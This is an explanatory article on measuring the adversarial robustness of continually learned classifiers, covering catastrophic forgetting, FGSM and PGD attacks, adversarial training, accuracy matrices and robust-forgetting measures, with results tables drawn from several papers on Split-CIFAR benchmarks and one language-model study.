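# Evaluating the robustness of continually learned classifiers: why standard accuracy alone overstates the reliability of incremental models

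## What is a continually learned classifier, and what does it mean to attack one?

A continually learned classifier is a model that sorts inputs, most often images, into classes that it learned in stages instead of all at once. At each stage, its developers train it on new data, with little or no access to data from earlier stages. Researchers call this continual or incremental learning. Its main attraction is that it costs less than retraining the whole network from scratch. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies tend to retrain this way when new data arrive, because updating a network on the new data alone does not work. Attacking a continually learned classifier means deliberately altering its inputs, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that it returns the wrong class.

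The running example is based on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Like many other papers, *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues) splits it into five stages of two classes for continual learning, a benchmark called Split-CIFAR-10. The classes arrive in label order, with airplanes and automobiles first, then birds and cats, deer and dogs, frogs and horses, and finally ships and trucks. Split-CIFAR-100 has ten stages of ten classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. Split-Tiny-ImageNet, which *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) also uses, has ten stages of twenty classes.

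The central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. Training on birds and cats moves the network's weights toward values that suit birds and cats, and nothing in ordinary training keeps them near the values that suited airplanes. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found drastic forgetting after even a little training on new data, although Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had thought in 1986 that the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on older material. The same network can learn both sets of data when its training mixes them, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

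On Split-CIFAR-10 the effect is nearly total. Mi and colleagues trained a network in successive stages with no countermeasure, and it ended up classifying only 19.66% of the test images correctly. Joint training on all ten classes at once gave 91.81%. The lower figure is roughly what a network would score if it recognised nearly every ship and truck and nothing else.

### Three settings

The difficulty of the problem depends on what information comes with a test image. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three cases.

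In the task-incremental setting, the tester tells the model which stage the image comes from. For a photograph from stage 3, the model only has to choose between deer and dog, so random guessing would be right half the time. In the class-incremental setting, the model has to choose without this information among all the classes seen so far, which number ten after the last stage. In the domain-incremental setting, the classes stay the same but the conditions change, as when a system learns to recognise the same objects first indoors and then outdoors.

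The three problems are to learn the functions (x, c) → y, x → y and x → (c, y), where x is the input, c is the stage and y is the label within a stage. A class-incremental model must therefore work out the stage as well as the label, even if no part of the network explicitly predicts the stage. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example of how much it helps to be told the stage. If a stage contained a single class, naming the stage would give away the answer.

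### Methods against forgetting

Most methods belong to one of three families, or combine them.

Weight regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that were important for earlier stages. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known example, the penalty is ½ Σₖ Fₖ(θₖ − bₖ)², where θₖ is the current value of weight k, bₖ is its value at the end of the previous stage, and Fₖ is an estimate of its importance.

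Distillation constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps a copy of the previous model but no old images. When birds and cats arrive, the old copy scores each new photograph as airplane or automobile, and the training loss penalises the new model for departing from those scores. This works tolerably when images from different stages have similar structure, but bird photographs may not reveal much about what the network learned about airplanes. Some papers, including *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2025), classify LwF as a regularisation method.

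Rehearsal methods keep a small buffer of earlier examples and mix them into later training. The simplest form, experience replay (ER), adds the loss on the replayed images to the loss on the new ones. One of the two buffer sizes that Mi and colleagues tried on Split-CIFAR-10 was only 200 images, or about 20 per class by the end of training, compared with 5,000 per class in the original training set.

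iCaRL, which Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, designed for the class-incremental setting, joins rehearsal to distillation and changes the way the model reaches its decision. It stores at most K images, shared equally among the classes so far, and selects them so that their average feature vector (the network's internal description of an image) lies close to the average of the whole class. A new image gets the class whose stored images have the nearest average. The reason for this rule is that an ordinary output layer has a separate set of weights for each class, and these go out of date whenever later training changes the features. An average over stored images changes along with the features.

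van de Ven and colleagues compared such methods on Split MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in five stages of two, and on Split-CIFAR-100. The figures below are percentages of unaltered test images classified correctly after the last stage. ER and iCaRL could store 100 images per class.

| Method | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split-CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
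|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 8.24 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 | 25.57 |
| ER | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 37.57 |
| iCaRL | – | – | 92.49 | 37.83 |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 49.78 |

EWC looks almost perfect in the first column and useless in the third, on the same digits. van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because a method that learns to tell 2 from 3 while preserving the distinction between 0 and 1 never has to compare a 1 with a 2. Rehearsal allows that comparison because old and new classes appear together in training. The task-incremental scores also make the methods look better than they are, because five separate small networks, one per stage and with no possibility of forgetting, reached 99.57%, which is better than EWC or ER.

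### The accuracy matrix

One number at the end says little about how a model got there, so researchers test after every stage and arrange the results in a matrix. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced it as part of a set of metrics for continual learning. The entry a(i,j) is the accuracy on the test images of stage j after the model has learned stage i. In the running example, a(1,1) is the accuracy on airplanes and automobiles when these are all the model has seen, and a(5,1) is the accuracy on the same test images after ships and trucks. The final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

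A = (1/T) · [a(T,1) + a(T,2) + … + a(T,T)]

where T is the number of stages. This is the headline figure in most papers. It weights every stage equally, which is harmless when all stages have the same number of classes.

Very different models can have the same average accuracy. In their chapter, van de Ven and colleagues describe two hypothetical models trained on two stages. One forgets everything from the first stage, scoring 0% on it and 100% on the second. The other scores 100% on the first stage and 0% on the second because it learns nothing new. Both average 50%. Forgetting measures, which compare entries within a column, distinguish the two.

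Comparisons within a column also need care. In the class-incremental setting, a(1,1) comes from a choice between two classes and a(5,1) from a choice among ten, so part of the drop reflects a harder classification problem and would occur without any forgetting. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of methods, relies mainly on average accuracy for this reason.

The definition also allows altered images. Cho and colleagues fill a second matrix of the same shape with the accuracy on attacked images, and much of the testing of incremental models consists of comparing the two matrices.

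### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies because someone made a small change to a correctly classified input for that purpose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credit the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others, who found examples that the human eye could not distinguish from the originals.

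The perturbation budget ε defines "slightly". In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Colour images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255, common in work on CIFAR images, lets each value move up or down by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) at once.

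That large number makes small shifts dangerous, according to Goodfellow and colleagues. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and let m be the average size of a weight. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, changes the sum by ε·m·n. For a fixed budget ε, the effect therefore grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

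Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to any network whose gradients the attacker can compute:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class, θ the network's weights and L the loss, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every value in the direction that raises the loss, by the full budget, in a single step.

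Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For example, with a pixel value of 100, a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient keeps pointing upward. A fifth step would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again, a correction FGSM cannot make. Testers commonly start PGD from a random point within the budget.

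Attacks that take more steps can lower accuracy further. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network under several attacks with the same budget of 8 levels. The network classified 56.1% of the images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. A robustness figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the attack and budget that produced it. Many recent papers add AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning.

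### Adversarial training

The network in that experiment had already gone through the standard defence, adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for given weights, the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep this worst loss low on average (E) over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a wide network reached 95.2% after normal training and 87.3%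 after adversarial training.

The formula stays the same in continual learning, but there are fewer images to use. Mi and colleagues average over the current stage's data plus the buffer. At stage 5 of Split-CIFAR-10 with a 200-image buffer, that average covers 10,000 photographs of ships and trucks and at most 200 of the other eight classes, which are the only images available to maintain the model's resistance on those classes.

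### Counting the two accuracies

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of the same test images that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Suppose that a tester takes one image from each class after stage 5, in the class-incremental setting, and gets these results:

| True class (stage) | Answer, unaltered | Answer, attacked | Standard | Robust |
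|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane (1) | ship | ship | wrong | wrong |
| Automobile (1) | automobile | truck | right | wrong |
| Bird (2) | frog | frog | wrong | wrong |
| Cat (2) | cat | dog | right | wrong |
| Deer (3) | horse | horse | wrong | wrong |
| Dog (3) | dog | cat | right | wrong |
| Frog (4) | frog | frog | right | right |
| Horse (4) | deer | deer | wrong | wrong |
| Ship (5) | ship | airplane | right | wrong |
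| Truck (5) | truck | truck | right | right |

Standard accuracy is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and robust accuracy is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The four images that the model misclassified before the attack count as errors in both figures, because an attacker may choose to change nothing. Counted this way, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which Kim and Lee compute only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Here the attack succeeded on four of those six images, or 67%. This rate leaves out the mistakes the model makes without an attack, so a model that has forgotten most of its classes can still have a low attack success rate.

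Grouping the same ten images by stage gives the last row of each accuracy matrix, which is 50, 50, 50, 50 and 100% for unaltered images and 0, 0, 0, 50 and 50% under attack.

In all four of the original mistakes, the classifier chose a class from another stage. A task-incremental test would rule out those answers and most of the attacker's successes. Real models' results also depend on the setting. Mi and colleagues combined ER with adversarial training on Split-CIFAR-10, using the 200-image buffer, and tested with 20-step PGD. Standard accuracy was 84.49% and robust accuracy was 44.30% in the task-incremental setting, compared with 28.18% and 17.86% in the class-incremental setting.

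## How far does standard accuracy overstate the reliability of an incremental model?

Mi and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of the two accuracies. They trained ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, on Split-CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, repeating every run with three random seeds. They attacked the final models using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They tested plain ER and three methods that build on it. DER stores the network's output scores with each buffered image and trains later versions of the model to reproduce them. DER++ also uses the stored labels, and X-DER adds a mask that limits how far training on new classes can suppress the old ones.

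The table gives their class-incremental results in percent. The last column divides robust by standard accuracy for the adversarially trained models.

| Method (buffer size) | Standard, ordinary training | Robust, ordinary training | Standard, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 91.81 | 0.00 | 79.33 | 50.93 | 0.64 |
| No countermeasure | 19.66 | 5.17 | 19.34 | 15.65 | 0.81 |
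| ER (200) | 48.80 | 0.27 | 28.18 | 17.86 | 0.63 |
| ER (5,120) | 83.34 | 0.08 | 61.88 | 27.28 | 0.44 |
| DER (200) | 62.71 | 0.01 | 35.79 | 16.44 | 0.46 |
| DER (5,120) | 83.99 | 0.07 | 56.58 | 23.26 | 0.41 |
| DER++ (200) | 65.55 | 0.24 | 45.43 | 14.46 | 0.32 |
| DER++ (5,120) | 85.74 | 1.51 | 68.67 | 26.95 | 0.39 |
| X-DER (200) | 60.96 | 0.00 | 34.04 | 16.82 | 0.49 |
| X-DER (5,120) | 69.93 | 0.21 | 34.29 | 19.24 | 0.56 |

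### Models without a defence

With ordinary training and a 200-image buffer, ER classifies 48.80% of the unaltered test images correctly. Under attack it gets 0.27% right, or about 27 of the 10,000 images. Raising the buffer to 5,120 images, about a tenth of the training set, lifts standard accuracy to 83.34%, but robust accuracy is still only 0.08%. A developer who looked only at standard accuracy would think the second model far more reliable than the first, although both misclassify almost every image under this attack.

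Any undefended network collapses under PGD. The jointly trained one falls from 91.81% to 0.00%, which is no better than either incremental model, so the near-zero figures are not evidence against incremental training. They do show that standard accuracy does not indicate how robust an undefended model is. The eight rehearsal models range from 48.80% to 85.74% on unaltered images, but none exceeds 1.51% under attack. The network with no countermeasure against forgetting is by far the least accurate on unaltered images, yet it has the highest robust accuracy at 5.17%, though with a standard deviation of 2.58 points across seeds.

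### What incremental training costs

Measuring how incremental training affects robustness requires models that are robust to begin with. Cho and colleagues note that research on adversarial training has mostly assumed that data for all classes are available. Under that condition, the adversarially trained joint model classifies 50.93% of the attacked images correctly. ER with adversarial training reaches 17.86% with the small buffer and 27.28% with the large one.

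Mi and colleagues define two measures for this comparison. The clean relative decrease (CRD) is the standard accuracy that a method loses when adversarial training replaces ordinary training:

CRD = S(ordinary) − S(adversarial)

The robust relative decrease (RRD) takes the robust accuracy that adversarial training adds under joint training and subtracts what it adds under the continual method:

RRD = [R_joint(adversarial) − R_joint(ordinary)] − [R(adversarial) − R(ordinary)]

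Here S and R are the final average standard and robust accuracy. For ER with the large buffer, CRD is 83.34 − 61.88 = 21.46 points, compared with 12.48 for joint training. RRD is (50.93 − 0.00) − (27.28 − 0.08) = 23.73 points. With the small buffer, CRD is 20.62 and RRD is 33.34. Adversarial training therefore lowers standard accuracy more when the classes arrive in stages than when they arrive together, and it adds only about a third to a half as much robustness.

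The published values of both measures average the class-incremental and task-incremental settings, which can hide large differences between the two. The CRD of 13.53 for ER with the large buffer, for example, is the mean of 21.46 and 5.60. The RRD published for the same model is 18.80, but the accuracies printed beside it give about 20.9. Anyone using these measures should recompute them from the accuracies, separately for each setting.

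Differences in points are also hard to compare when the highest accuracy is 79% on one measure and 51% on the other. Relative to the joint model's accuracy, ER with the small buffer falls about 65% short on both measures, so standard accuracy reflects the damage fairly. With the large buffer, ER falls 22% short on unaltered images and 46% short on attacked ones, while DER++ falls 13% and 47% short. Standard accuracy is most misleading here for the models that come closest to joint training.

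The task-incremental results have the same pattern. ER with adversarial training and the large buffer scores 91.24% on unaltered images, less than four points below the joint model's 94.80%. Under attack, it scores 56.59%, eighteen points below the joint model's 74.63%.

### Reading the ratio of robust to standard accuracy

Dividing robust accuracy by standard accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This ratio is one minus the attack success rate as Kim and Lee compute it, so the joint model's 0.64 means that PGD caused errors on 36% of the images the model had classified correctly. For ER, the ratio is 0.63 with the small buffer and 0.44 with the large one. The larger buffer adds 33.7 points of standard accuracy but only 9.4 points of robust accuracy, a net gain of about 28 images classified correctly under attack for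 every 100 more classified correctly without it.

The ratio lets a reader who sees an accuracy of 61.88% conclude that fewer than half of those correct answers are safe from this attack at this budget. But it is a poor score for ranking models. ER's ratio fell as the buffer grew, even though the model with the larger buffer was more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images.

The highest ratio in the table, 0.81, belongs to the network that has forgotten nearly everything. If all its correct answers come from the last stage, it recognises about 97% of ships and trucks in unaltered images and 78% under attack. It has in effect become a two-class model, which gives the attacker fewer wrong answers to aim for. The joint model has almost the same ratio, 0.79, when the tester restricts it to the two classes of each stage. A similar effect probably raises the ratio of ER with the small buffer,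 whose accuracy on earlier stages drops by an average of 80.58 points from its best value. The match between its ratio and the joint model's therefore doesn't show that incremental training left its robustness intact.

Larger buffers do not consistently lower the ratio either. It falls for ER and DER but rises for DER++ and X-DER. In the task-incremental setting, it also rises for ER, from 0.52 to 0.62. On Split-CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting, the ratio for ER with adversarial training falls from 0.47 with 500 stored images to 0.38 with 2,000. All eight rehearsal models on Split-CIFAR-10 do have a lower ratio than the joint model's 0.64, although the difference is negligible for ER with the small buffer.

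### When the ranking changes

Even if standard accuracy overstates robustness, it could still be useful for choosing between models if it ranks them correctly by robustness. Mi and colleagues provide a test of this with seven training methods, each of which combines ER with some form of adversarial training and uses a 200-image buffer.

TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version. FAT stops each training attack as soon as it succeeds, and LBGAT also makes the network imitate a model trained on ordinary images. SCORE measures both kinds of error by squared differences. Mi and colleagues propose additions that adjust the output scores so that attacked images of new classes do less harm to old classes, and that keep in the buffer only images that fooled the network in fewer than five of ten attack steps.

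| Training method with ER | Standard accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE | 48.65 | 0.93 |
| TRADES with the additions | 43.34 | 18.35 |
| Plain adversarial training with the additions | 35.68 | 18.16 |
| FAT | 33.61 | 14.81 |
| Plain adversarial training | 28.18 | 16.94 |
| LBGAT | 25.68 | 16.56 |
| TRADES | 22.42 | 15.53 |

The method with the best standard accuracy has by far the lowest accuracy under attack. Spearman's rank correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy under attack is 0.04, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation is this low largely because of SCORE; without that method, it rises to 0.66. Six or seven methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but even one misranked model can lead to a poor choice when models are selected by standard accuracy.

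SCORE's result may be unfair to the method, because Mi and colleagues kept the settings from its original paper, which they suggest are probably unsuited to continual learning. That makes the case more instructive for someone testing a finished model. The developers would have had reason to think adversarial training had protected the model, and a test on unaltered images would have ranked it best of the seven. SCORE showed the same pattern in other experiments. With 5,120 stored images, it reached 51.37% standard accuracy and 1.10% AutoAttack accuracy. On Split-CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, it reached 30.10% and 0.51%, while plain adversarial training reached 18.77% and 7.01%.

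The comparison of rehearsal methods contains a less extreme case. With adversarial training and the small buffer, DER++ is 17 points more accurate than ER on unaltered images but more than 3 points less accurate under PGD. With the large buffer, DER++ still leads by almost 7 points on unaltered images, but the two are practically level under attack.

*SHIELD* (2026), from a second group, reports similar results for continual learning methods on Permuted MNIST, a benchmark in which each stage scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed order. Three of the methods have almost the same accuracy when the images are not attacked. GEM, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed together with the accuracy matrix, scores 96.4%. GPM and DGP, which steer weight updates away from directions that matter for earlier stages, score 97.2% and 97.6%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy falls to 12.1%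 for GEM, 70.4% for GPM and 81.6% for DGP. The size of GEM's drop depends heavily on the attack, since it still scores 75.5% under PGD.

*SHIELD* compares methods on Split-CIFAR-100, treating each stage as a separate ten-class problem. It reports standard accuracy of 56.8% for EWC, 58.2% for GPM and 59.36% for its own method, which uses one network to generate the weights of another and trains with guaranteed bounds on the effect of small input changes. Under AutoAttack, their accuracies fall to 12.6%, 34.4% and 54.55%. The last figure deserves some caution because the same model scores only 47.71% under single-step FGSM, a weaker attack that should do less damage with an equal budget. The 54.55% figure also rests on only two seeds, and the figures for the other methods come with no measure of spread. Even without *SHIELD*'s own method, the comparison shows a large gap in robustness, since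 EWC and GPM differ by 1.4 points on unaltered images and by almost 22 under attack.

### Transformers and pre-trained models

ResNet-18 is an old design, and Split-CIFAR-10 models usually start from random weights. Many newer systems use transformers, which developers often pretrain on very large datasets and then adapt in stages. Neither change necessarily closes the gap.

Changing the architecture alone did little. When Mi and colleagues combined ER and adversarial training with a vision transformer, again on Split-CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, the model reached 29.22% standard and 17.71% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 28.18% and 16.94% for ResNet-18. Their additions raised standard accuracy by 7.5 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.2 points on ResNet-18, but by 11.2 and 12.5 points on the transformer, to 40.41% and 30.24%. A tester who knew only that an update had raised standard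 accuracy by about ten points could not have told whether AutoAttack accuracy had risen by a similar amount or barely changed.

The closest evidence for pre-trained models comes from text. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to six tasks in succession. Four were classification tasks, such as detecting anger in tweets, and two involved writing summaries or headlines. They froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, a technique known as LoRA. Their method, AdvCL, has three components. The first trains the model on small worst-case changes to the numerical vectors that represent words. The second stops the model's internal representations from clustering too tightly around the current task, and the third pulls them toward those of the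 previous task.

Each score below is an average of accuracy on the classification tasks and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, on the other two tasks. The right-hand column gives the mean score over five kinds of altered input.

| Method | Unaltered inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 55.21 | 37.47 |
| EWC | 55.42 | 36.61 |
| Replay | 55.61 | 40.85 |
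| Sequential, first component of AdvCL | 55.90 | 43.23 |
| Sequential, second component of AdvCL | 55.29 | 36.24 |
| Sequential, all of AdvCL | 56.64 | 44.22 |
| Replay, first component of AdvCL | 57.89 | 45.75 |

Sequential training, EWC and replay score within half a point of one another on unaltered inputs but more than four points apart on altered ones. Joint training on all six tasks scored only 52.92 on unaltered inputs, below plain sequential training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to possible conflicts between the tasks. Learning the tasks in sequence therefore had not lowered the model's standard accuracy, yet the sequentially trained model still scored almost 18 points lower on altered inputs.

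Liu and colleagues also conclude that the relationship between the two kinds of performance is "not a simple trade-off". Adding all of AdvCL to sequential training raised the standard score by 1.4 points and the score on altered inputs by 6.8. But when they presented the tasks in another order, the second and third components, each used alone, raised the standard score by 1.5 and 0.8 points respectively and lowered the score under PGD by about 2 points.

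This is compatible with the positive CRD values on Split-CIFAR-10, where adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of every method. Forgetting reduces both standard and robust accuracy, so a remedy for forgetting can raise both. When Mi and colleagues added their adjustments to TRADES, standard accuracy rose by 20.9 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 2.8. Adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy, but better retention can often raise an incremental model's accuracy so much that the loss is hard to see in the totals. Testers therefore cannot infer even the direction of change in one accuracy from a change in the other.

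The AdvCL figures are weaker evidence about real attackers than the image results are. Four of the five alterations act on the word vectors inside the model, which someone typing text cannot change directly, and one of those four is random. Liu and colleagues found that, at the budget used in training, mapping the altered vectors back to the nearest words always returned the original text. A user could make only the fifth alteration, which introduces synonyms and typing errors. The first component of AdvCL also trains on the same kind of change that the PGD tests apply, which gives it an advantage on those tests.

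Other 2026 work gives reasons to doubt that pre-training solves the problem for images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) adversarially trains pre-trained vision transformers, without incremental stages. With LoRA, an 85-million-parameter network reached 79.51% standard and 38.63% AutoAttack accuracy. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, LoRA's robust accuracy collapsed to more than 9 points below the 14.34% of the paper's own method. The suggested explanation is that the small matrices LoRA adds leave too little freedom to learn robustness when the new data differ strongly from the pre-training data. Incremental learners that freeze the backbone and train only such matrices could hit the same limit at every stage that introduces unfamiliar data.

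*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) studies pre-trained robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Several studies had reported that such models forget almost nothing when they learn new tasks in sequence, but none had tested the learned tasks under conditions unlike those of training. The paper does this for models that use experience replay. It also cites the ImageNet-RIB benchmark, where the models with the most diverse pre-training lost the most performance under unfamiliar conditions after fine-tuning. Both cases involve ordinary changes in conditions, not attacks. The missing experiment would train a pre-trained image classifier in stages, measure its standard and robust accuracy, and compare both with those of a jointly trained model.

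### Does it matter if nobody attacks?

Even if all these figures are accurate, their importance is open to doubt, because PGD searches for changes that cause errors, while the changes caused by cameras and bad weather are not chosen to cause errors. ER's 0.27% accuracy under PGD therefore does not estimate how often the undefended model would be right in everyday use.

A model that resists small worst-case changes to its input may not handle ordinary changes any better. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared CLIP, a model that links images and text, with an adversarially robust version on naturally occurring variation rather than computed perturbations. The robust version did worse in most cases across classification, segmentation and answering questions about images. CLIP is not an incremental learner, but the result is a reason not to choose an incremental model by robust accuracy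 alone when attacks are unlikely.

How far standard accuracy overstates reliability depends on who benefits from a mistake. Some users of a filter for prohibited images want to get past it, and they will look for inputs on which it fails. For such a system, robust accuracy is a much better measure of reliability than standard accuracy, although a real attacker may know less about the network than PGD assumes, or may make changes larger than 8/255.

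Where nobody has such a motive, the objection weakens the case for robust accuracy but does not strengthen the case for standard accuracy. The usual test images come from the same collection as the training images and do not get darker or blurrier from one stage to the next. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Siamese Expansion Framework for Improving Robustness in Online Continual Learning*, argue that research on continual learning concentrates on forgetting and often neglects robustness. Their example is autonomous driving, where changes in lighting and surroundings often make the data noisy and can cause safety problems. A developer of such a system would need a third measure of accuracy, taken on images with realistic changes of this kind, because neither standard nor robust accuracy can substitute for it.

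## How is the loss of robustness tracked from stage to stage, and what causes it?

The accuracy matrix for attacked images shows how robustness changes from stage to stage. Its entry r(i,j) is the robust accuracy on stage j after the model has learned stage i. The tester has to run the attack again after every stage, because the image changes that fool the stage-2 model are not necessarily the worst ones for the stage-3 model. For five stages, the full matrix has 15 entries, and its last row has five.

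### Two measures of lost robustness

Cho and colleagues reduce the matrix to one number, robust backward transfer:

R-BWT = (1/(T−1)) · Σₜ [r(T,t) − r(t,t)], for t = 1 to T−1

R-BWT is the average change in robust accuracy on each stage from just after the model learned it to the end of training. It leaves out the last stage because no training follows it. An R-BWT of −20 means that robust accuracy on earlier stages fell by an average of 20 points.

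Mi and colleagues start from the best earlier score instead:

F = (1/(T−1)) · Σⱼ [max over l < T of r(l,j) − r(T,j)], for j = 1 to T−1

A positive F means a loss. The two measures can also disagree about whether robustness was lost. Suppose that robust accuracy on airplanes and automobiles is 40% after stage 1, rises to 55% after stage 2 because the model has learned sturdier features, and ends at 45%. R-BWT is then a gain of 5 points, while F is a loss of 10. Because the best score is never lower than the score just after learning, F is always at least as large as −R-BWT, and the two are equal in size only if no stage's score rises above its first value before the end. F also requires the whole matrix, whereas R-BWT needs only the diagonal and the last row. Liu and colleagues report both kinds of measure for their language model.

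### Low forgetting can mean there was little to forget

Consider two hypothetical models trained in three stages.

| Model | Robust accuracy when learned (stages 1, 2, 3) | Robust accuracy at the end | Final average | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80 | 10, 20, 80 | 36.7 | −65 |
| B | 20, 20, 20 | 18, 19, 20 | 19.0 | −1.5 |

Model A loses 70 points on stage 1 and 60 on stage 2, an average of 65, while model B loses 2 and 1. Someone who looked only at R-BWT would choose B, although A classifies almost twice as many attacked images correctly. The final average favors A, but a reader who relied on it alone could overlook that A is less robust than B on stage 1.

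A model that was never robust has little robustness to lose, so its R-BWT is bound to be close to zero. When all stages have equally many test images, a simple identity links the numbers:

final average = average when learned + ((T−1)/T) · R-BWT

For model A, this gives 80 − (2/3) · 65 = 36.7. Papers often publish the final average and R-BWT but not the diagonal of the matrix, and a reader can use this identity to calculate the diagonal's average.

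The experiments of Mi and colleagues include a real case like the example, in which ER with ordinary training and a 200-image buffer has a robust forgetting of only 12.60 points on Split-CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raises robust forgetting to 69.58 points, but it also raises final robust accuracy from 0.27% to 17.86%. The undefended model's robust accuracy averaged about 10%, and the adversarially trained model's about 74%, if each earlier stage is counted at its best score and the last stage at its final score.

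Cho and colleagues show that the problem remains when every model is adversarially trained. The table covers Split-CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images and 20-step PGD. The last column is calculated from the identity. ER-ACE is a replay method where new images compete only with the classes in the current batch, LUCIR rebalances old and new classes, and FLAIR is Cho and colleagues' own method.

| Method, with adversarial training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | R-BWT | Robust accuracy when learned |
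|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further method | 52.73 | 24.34 | −59.35 | 71.8 |
| ER-ACE | 62.93 | 20.17 | −23.05 | 38.6 |
| LUCIR | 62.90 | 29.23 | −30.71 | 53.8 |
| FLAIR | 63.81 | 30.28 | −12.08 | 39.9 |

ER-ACE has ten points more standard accuracy than plain adversarial training and forgets far less robustness, yet it ends up less robust. FLAIR improves R-BWT by 47 points over plain adversarial training but final robust accuracy by only 6, because its models are much less robust on each stage when they first learn it. This lower initial robustness is partly a good sign, because a model that assigns nearly every image to one of the newest classes gets an inflated score on the newest stage.

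On Split-CIFAR-100, ER and ER-ACE both finish with 7.00% accuracy under PGD, but ER has an R-BWT of −30.21 and ER-ACE has one of −15.14. When Cho and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with MobileNetV2, a smaller network, LUCIR had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR-10, at 29.00%, despite an R-BWT of −50.21. FLAIR reached 27.32% with an R-BWT of −10.00.

The same weakness affects backward transfer on unaltered images. *MANGO* (2026), which studies models that see each training image only once, reports a backward transfer of +0.51 points for ER-ACE on CIFAR-100 and −46.91 for ER. It attributes such near-zero values to cautious updates that protect old classes at the expense of new ones, and therefore compares methods by accuracy. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which studies network attack detection,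 applies a stricter rule and considers a method usable only if forgetting and intransigence (the failure to learn new material) are both small. Researchers testing robustness can follow this rule by reporting R-BWT with the average robust accuracy, measured both when each task is learned and at the end of training.

### How much of the drop is forgetting?

In the class-incremental setting, robust accuracy drops partly because the number of classes grows, as standard accuracy does. Mi and colleagues' jointly trained model gives an idea of how much, since it has no earlier stages to forget. When it chooses among all ten classes instead of the two in each stage, its robust accuracy falls by about 24 points but its standard accuracy by only 15. These figures apply most directly to stage 1, because the incremental model already had more classes to choose from when it learned the later stages.

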